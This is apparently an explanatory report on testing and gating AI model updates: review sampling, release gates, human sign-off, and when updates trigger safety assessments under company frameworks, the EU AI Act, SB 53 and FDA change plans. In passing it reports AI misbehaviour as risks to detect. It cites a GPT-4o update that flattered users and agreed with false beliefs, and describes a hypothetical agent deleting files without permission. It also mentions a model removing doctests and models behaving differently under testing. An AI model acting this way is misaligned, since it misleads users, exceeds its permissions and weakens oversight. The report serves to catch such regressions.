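Reviewing the same number of pairs from every group keeps small groups from being missed. Suppose 4,800 pairs differ only in having more tables, and 12 involve emergencies. A random tenth of all the pairs would include about 480 of the table pairs but only about one emergency pair, with a 28 percent chance of including none. If staff instead review eight pairs from each group, they see eight of the 12 emergency pairs.

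How much eight reviews can reveal depends on how many harmful pairs the group contains. The average group has 80 pairs.

| Harmful pairs in a group of 80 | Chance that eight random reviews include at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 91% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 1 | 10% |

Eight reviews are therefore enough to identify a group that is mostly bad, but not to clear a group that may contain a few dangerous answers. Such mixed groups can easily occur, because software that sorts by form may put a question about a missing booking time with a question about how much bleach a child drank. The company should sort by subject as well as by form, so that emergencies are in their own groups.

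Eight reviews per group is a starting point. The staff can stop after two reviews of the tables and use the remaining six to read the last four emergencies and two pairs from another group. Any pair that fits no group should get its own review, since clustering tends to lose such cases. Picking a group's eight pairs at random lets the company estimate how much of the group is harmful, though picking them by furthest point first is better for finding a second problem in the group.

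### Auditing the differences that nobody flagged

The other 88,000 pairs may also contain regressions. The software may have treated two answers as equivalent because they differ by only one word, such as "can" and "can't." To estimate how often this happens, the company can use some of its reviews on pairs chosen at random from those the software didn't flag. Reading six pairs per group instead of eight would leave 300 reviews for this sample.

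If none of the 300 shows a regression, the 3/n bound puts the true rate below 1 percent, so there could still be up to 880 missed regressions. If three do, the best estimate is about 880 missed regressions, and the true number is probably between 180 and 2,500. In that case, the company should fix the software that flags differences before it relies on the other reviews.

The audit leaves fewer reviews for flagged pairs. In a group of 80 pairs with eight harmful ones, six reviews have a 48 percent chance of including at least one harmful pair, down from 59 percent with eight reviews. The audit is probably still worthwhile, because reading more flagged pairs can't show what the software failed to flag. The company should mix the audited pairs with the others without labeling them, since a reviewer who knows that the software didn't flag a pair may read it less carefully.

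### Blocks, warnings and sign-off

Review matters only if its result can change the release. A release gate stops a release until a stated condition is met. Companies can combine gates with warnings, which don't stop the release.

| Method | What happens | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | The release stops until the candidate passes | Clear standards and reliable tests | A badly chosen threshold |
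| Warning | Staff get a report and the release continues | Minor changes that are easy to undo | People ignore it |
| Human sign-off | The release waits for a named person's approval | Conflicting evidence and new kinds of change | Fatigue, deference and pressure |

Alteron's "hard-fail" and "soft-warning" levels correspond to the first two. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, combine an automatic check with human review, for companies that build products on another company's model. Their method has three parts:

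- A production contract states what the model must do in this product, with a measurable threshold for each requirement.
- A test suite groups prompts by type of risk and scores each group separately, so that gains in one can't hide losses in another.
- A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract. If any score misses its threshold, the gate blocks the update and starts a review.

For an assistant that writes code, for example, one proposal is to require that more than 95 percent of database programs pass their tests, that 100 percent of structured data be in the right format, and that there be no security violations. After a failure, the company can change its prompts, revise its workflow or switch to a fallback, then test again.

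In a trial, Chishti and colleagues ran each of 25 prompts three to five times on seven Claude models. Authentication and database code stayed stable, while answers in JSON, a common data format, changed more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in additional data that a program might not be written to handle. The trial shows that separate scores can reveal such changes, but it is too small to show how well the gate works.

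One result could easily be due to chance. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. The researchers suggest that an unannounced change to the service caused the failure. But if the model had a constant 20 percent chance of failing that test on each run, it would pass all five runs one day and fail at least one of five the next about 22 percent of the time.

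They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. A threshold also means little without a sample size. A model that gets the format right 99 percent of the time would pass a 100 percent requirement about 78 percent of the time in a test of 25 answers, but only 5 percent of the time in a test of 300. A model whose true pass rate is 96 percent would fail to score above 95 percent in about 37 percent of tests with 100 answers. A company should set the number of answers along with the threshold, and have a person review results close to the threshold.

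A customer's gate also works only if the customer controls when to switch models. When Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 in October 2026, a gate could have shown customers that the new model failed their tests, but it couldn't have kept the old one available.

Developers can also release a model with an added safeguard, instead of holding it or releasing it as is. The August update of GPT-5.6 Sol also scored lower than its predecessor on sexual content, at 91.4 percent compared with 97.0. OpenAI released it with an additional safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. Adding a safeguard can be faster than retraining, but the company then needs to test the model and the safeguard together.

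The company in the clarifying-question example could use all three methods. It would automatically block the release if the model gave correct advice less often on the shortened poisoning messages, and issue a warning if the model used more tables. It would require sign-off if the model agreed with false beliefs slightly more often, or if an agent made even a single deletion.

### Objections to relying on people

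Reviewers get tired as they read more pairs. If reading three times as many cuts the share of problems they catch to less than a third of what it was, they catch fewer problems in total. A company can measure reviewers' catch rate by hiding known bad pairs among the real ones. If they catch 40 of 50, their catch rate is about 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 66 to 90 percent. The company can also use this rate as d in the expected-loss rule, at least for problems like the planted ones. False alarms add to fatigue. OpenAI deliberately made the first monitor for its long-running model cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt people less often without weakening it.

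Some subjects also need expert reviewers, who are harder to find than general ones. For an update in October 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A company that releases a new version every few weeks can't easily consult that many experts each time, so it should save them for the severe cases that graders judge badly.

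A second objection is that people defer to numbers. Before the GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI had human judgment available, but the people responsible for the launch gave it less weight than the test results. To counter this, reviewers can record their opinions before they see any scores. The company can also decide in advance to hold a release when signals conflict until somebody has explained the conflict. That rule would have delayed the GPT-4o update. It would also have delayed the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, possibly unnecessarily if ordinary users were never at risk.

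Release pressure makes this worse, since people notice a delay more easily than a harm that was avoided. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can resist the pressure, though cancelling probably hurt the company less than usual because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, then less than four weeks old, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Cancelling a model that the company couldn't quickly replace would be a harder test. It helps if the person who signs off doesn't answer to the team responsible for the launch date. Publishing regressions also makes them harder to dismiss, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists safety reports even for small updates, such as the October 29 change to GPT-6 Luna.

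OpenAI missed the flattery by ignoring testers' vague impressions, but letting any tester veto an update could block good ones. If 20 testers each had an independent 5 percent chance of feeling uneasy about a harmless update, the company would block about 64 percent of its harmless updates.

A reasonable compromise is to pause the release briefly when a tester objects, while the tester turns the objection into something the company can test. The tester collects a few examples and describes the pattern, and other staff check it on new prompts. In April 2025, "it feels slightly off" might have become "it agrees with users who are wrong," which a company can test by adding a user's opinion to a factual question. This might still have failed, because some of the testers were thinking about tone and could have proposed the wrong test. If the new test finds nothing and the tester still objects,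 the person who signs off on the release has to decide and should record the reason. After ten or twenty updates, the company could see from those records whose doubts had tended to come before real problems.

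## When an update counts as a new model under safety rules

Before releasing a very capable model, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google assess whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. The work can include tests by outside specialists, so a company can't repeat all of it for every edit to a system prompt. A material change is one large enough that the earlier assessment no longer covers the system.

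### Three ways to draw the line

The simplest rules are based on what went into an update, usually the computing power used for training or the time since the last assessment. A developer knows both before running any tests, but they are poor guides to what changed. The training that made GPT-4o give violent advice used only 6,000 coding examples, a tiny amount compared with the model's original training.

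Other rules depend on measured capability, such as whether a model can now find unknown security flaws without help. Capability is a more direct measure of the danger, but somebody has to test the update to find out whether it needs an assessment.

Rules can also depend on observed behavior, such as how often an agent deletes files without permission. These rules can catch updates that change behavior but not capability, if the company has a suitable test and the model doesn't behave differently during testing.

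Laws use training compute mainly to define which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total.

### The companies' own rules

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Each report covers every model then publicly available, so even a small update is eventually reviewed. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment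 or automated research.

The policy doesn't define "significantly." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more exact. It required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic (2026) explains that it extended this interval from three months to six in October 2024 to avoid rushed testing, after finishing one round of evaluations three days late.

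Six months is a long time at the current pace of releases. If Anthropic had published reports on February 1 and August 1, 2026, four versions of Claude Opus would have come out between them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to models and updates based on their capability. It tracks whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. It covers a new release or an update if the result could plausibly reach a danger threshold that no existing safeguards report addresses. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any incremental update that brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability." A fine-tuned version of a model below the lower of the two danger thresholds ordinarily needs no extra safety measures.

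The capability rule had a large effect in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the higher threshold for cyberattacks, called Critical. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1, the first time OpenAI had given it to any model. The company also said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework and included stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It has apparently not yet published a new version of the framework.

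Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also relies on capability levels. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an unofficial summary of the previous version, lists first external deployments and "meaningful capability jumps" as the triggers for an assessment. Google DeepMind reorganized the framework's risk management section in April 2026, so the current wording may differ. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

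None of these policies would have required a new assessment of the 2025 GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI's framework, for example, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A company could follow all three policies and still release an assistant that delays advice about bleach.

### What the law requires

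The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a large initial training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. If the same company develops the model further, the result is legally the same model. For most updates, the question is therefore whether the old assessment still holds.

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the code. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined." This could happen if further training materially changed the model's capabilities, a new use materially increased the risk, or a serious incident occurred.

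For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code.

For the last of these, a company compares the model with a reference model whose risks it has good reason to consider acceptable. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on quick tests of relevant capabilities, raise materially different risks, or have known differences that could be expected to increase the danger. Differences in behavior count, but a company that hasn't looked for them may not know of any.

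SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase but requires large developers to explain how they decide what qualifies. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this law, but the document doesn't define a substantial modification. Its closest provision allows OpenAI to run lighter tests when it releases an updated model to determine whether the report needs updating. An outsider couldn't tell from this which updates require a report.

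It is also unclear whether incremental updates fall under the voluntary framework that a US executive order called for in June 2026. The framework is meant to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that officials wouldn't release details of the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Giving the government a full 30 days with every update would be difficult. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after 3.7, so it would have had to hand over 3.8 ten days before releasing 3.7.

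### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have a way to avoid repeating a full review for every update. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let makers submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without a new application. FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts:

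- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, both separately and together

Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its maker plans to retrain it on images from new scanners and promises to release the result only if it still detects at least 95 percent of strokes in a sealed test set. An update that meets the plan's conditions needs no new application. To make the program find tumors as well, the maker has to apply again, because the plan generally can't change what the program is for.

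A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so nobody can list everything an update might affect. A developer could still declare what should change and what must stay the same. The table shows how the company with the clarifying-question assistant might have done this.

| Part of the plan | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Planned change | The assistant asks for a missing time, place or number in booking requests |
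| What must stay the same | It advises calling poison control immediately, even when the message is short |
| Test | At least 95 percent correct on 280 shortened poisoning messages, plus the core suite |
| If the candidate fails | No release under the plan |

The baseline gave the right advice on 97.5 percent of the shortened messages. An equally reliable candidate would fall below the 95 percent minimum less than 1 percent of the time. The actual candidate, at 55 percent, would have failed. The core suite is there in case staff hadn't thought of poisonings when they wrote the plan.

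Such plans suit changes with a clear aim and test. Before switching to faster serving software, a company could promise that the new answers will differ from the old ones no more than the old system's answers differ between repeated runs. A plan is much less useful for training meant to improve a model's general reasoning, because the developer wants the improvement to spread to tasks nobody has listed.

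The FDA also reviews a plan before the maker can use it. An AI company that approved its own plan could make it too vague to rule out any change. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. If a provider specified a change at the initial assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification. That part of the law doesn't apply yet, and it wouldn't cover general-purpose models as such.

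### An edit to an agent's system prompt

Suppose a company runs an agent that tidies customers' shared files, with a system prompt that requires it to ask before deleting anything. The company then adds an instruction to finish tasks without interrupting the user, and the share of runs in which the agent deletes a file without permission rises from 2 to 10 percent.

A rule based on computing power would miss this edit, because it involved no training. A rule based on time would catch it only at the next scheduled assessment. Capability tests would probably miss it too, since the weights are the same, and the agent might score higher because it finishes more tasks. A behavioral test with about 135 runs of each version would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

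Some existing rules cover more than changes to a model's weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, and OpenAI reads the EU code as including new integrations that materially increase risk. But deleting a customer's files is far less severe than the harms these rules address, so the decision would depend on the company's internal review criteria. Anthropic has promised to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, so it doesn't have to decide which edits are large enough to test.

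### Many small updates

Cumulative drift is a large overall change made up of steps that each seem too small to matter. Suppose a company requires a new assessment whenever an update raises its AI agent's rate of unauthorized deletions by more than one percentage point. The last fully assessed version had a rate of 2 percent, and each later update adds 0.7 points.

| Update | Rate | Change from previous version | Change from assessed version |
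|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 2 | 3.4% | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 4.1% | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 6 | 6.2% | 0.7 points | 4.2 points |

If the company compares each update only with the version before it, no update reaches the threshold, even though the rate has tripled. If it compares each update with the assessed version, the second update triggers a new assessment. In general, if the threshold is τ, a series of k updates can add almost kτ without any single update exceeding τ.

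Comparing each update with a fixed older version also makes drift easier to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the first step, from 2.0 to 2.7 percent, a company would need about 7,300 runs of each version. For the same chance of detecting the whole rise, from 2.0 to 6.2 percent, it would need about 350. With 1,000 runs of each version, it would probably miss any given step but almost certainly detect the whole rise.

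Rules based on inputs and rules based on capability can both miss the combined effect of small updates if they apply to each update separately. For example, ten short training runs can each stay below a computing limit that they exceed together. Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed this by counting six months of accumulated improvements. The rules now in force use different reference points.

| Rule | What the new version is compared with |
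|---|---|
| OpenAI's main test | Fixed danger thresholds |
| OpenAI's test for incremental updates | Not stated, but probably the model it came from |
| Anthropic's test between reports | All models whose risks it has publicly analyzed |
| EU code's "similarly safe or safer" test | A reference model, normally one that has had a full assessment |
| FDA's test for changes outside a plan | The device as the FDA last cleared it |

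Fixed thresholds can catch drift because they apply however many steps a model took to reach them. OpenAI's exception for incremental updates weakens this protection if the company measures each increase from the previous version, because a model could then approach a threshold through several updates that were each too small to count as significant.

Anthropic's reference point can move too, because the analysis of an earlier model can appear in the safety report published when that model was released. If every release includes such an analysis, a new model requires a separate one only if it is significantly more capable than a very recent model. This is a problem only if each analysis mainly argues that the new model differs little from the last, instead of examining it thoroughly. In that case, the regular risk reports become the main protection against drift.

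In its guidance on device changes, the FDA advises makers to compare a changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared, even if they have sold several modified versions since then, and to consider the cumulative effect of the changes.

Keeping a fixed reference has drawbacks. The company has to keep an old model running, because saved answers don't cover new prompts. A grader's error rates may also differ more between versions a year apart than between consecutive ones. Most differences from an old version will be improvements the company wanted, so it makes sense to compare only behaviors that should never get worse, such as unauthorized deletions and poor emergency advice.

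The company still needs to compare each update with the previous version to find which update caused a problem. This comparison can also reveal a temporary change that a comparison with an older version would miss. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku removed the doctests that the versions before and after it kept.

The company should replace the reference version only after a newer version has passed a full assessment. If it replaced the reference every six months regardless, the agent could get slightly worse in each period without ever triggering a review.
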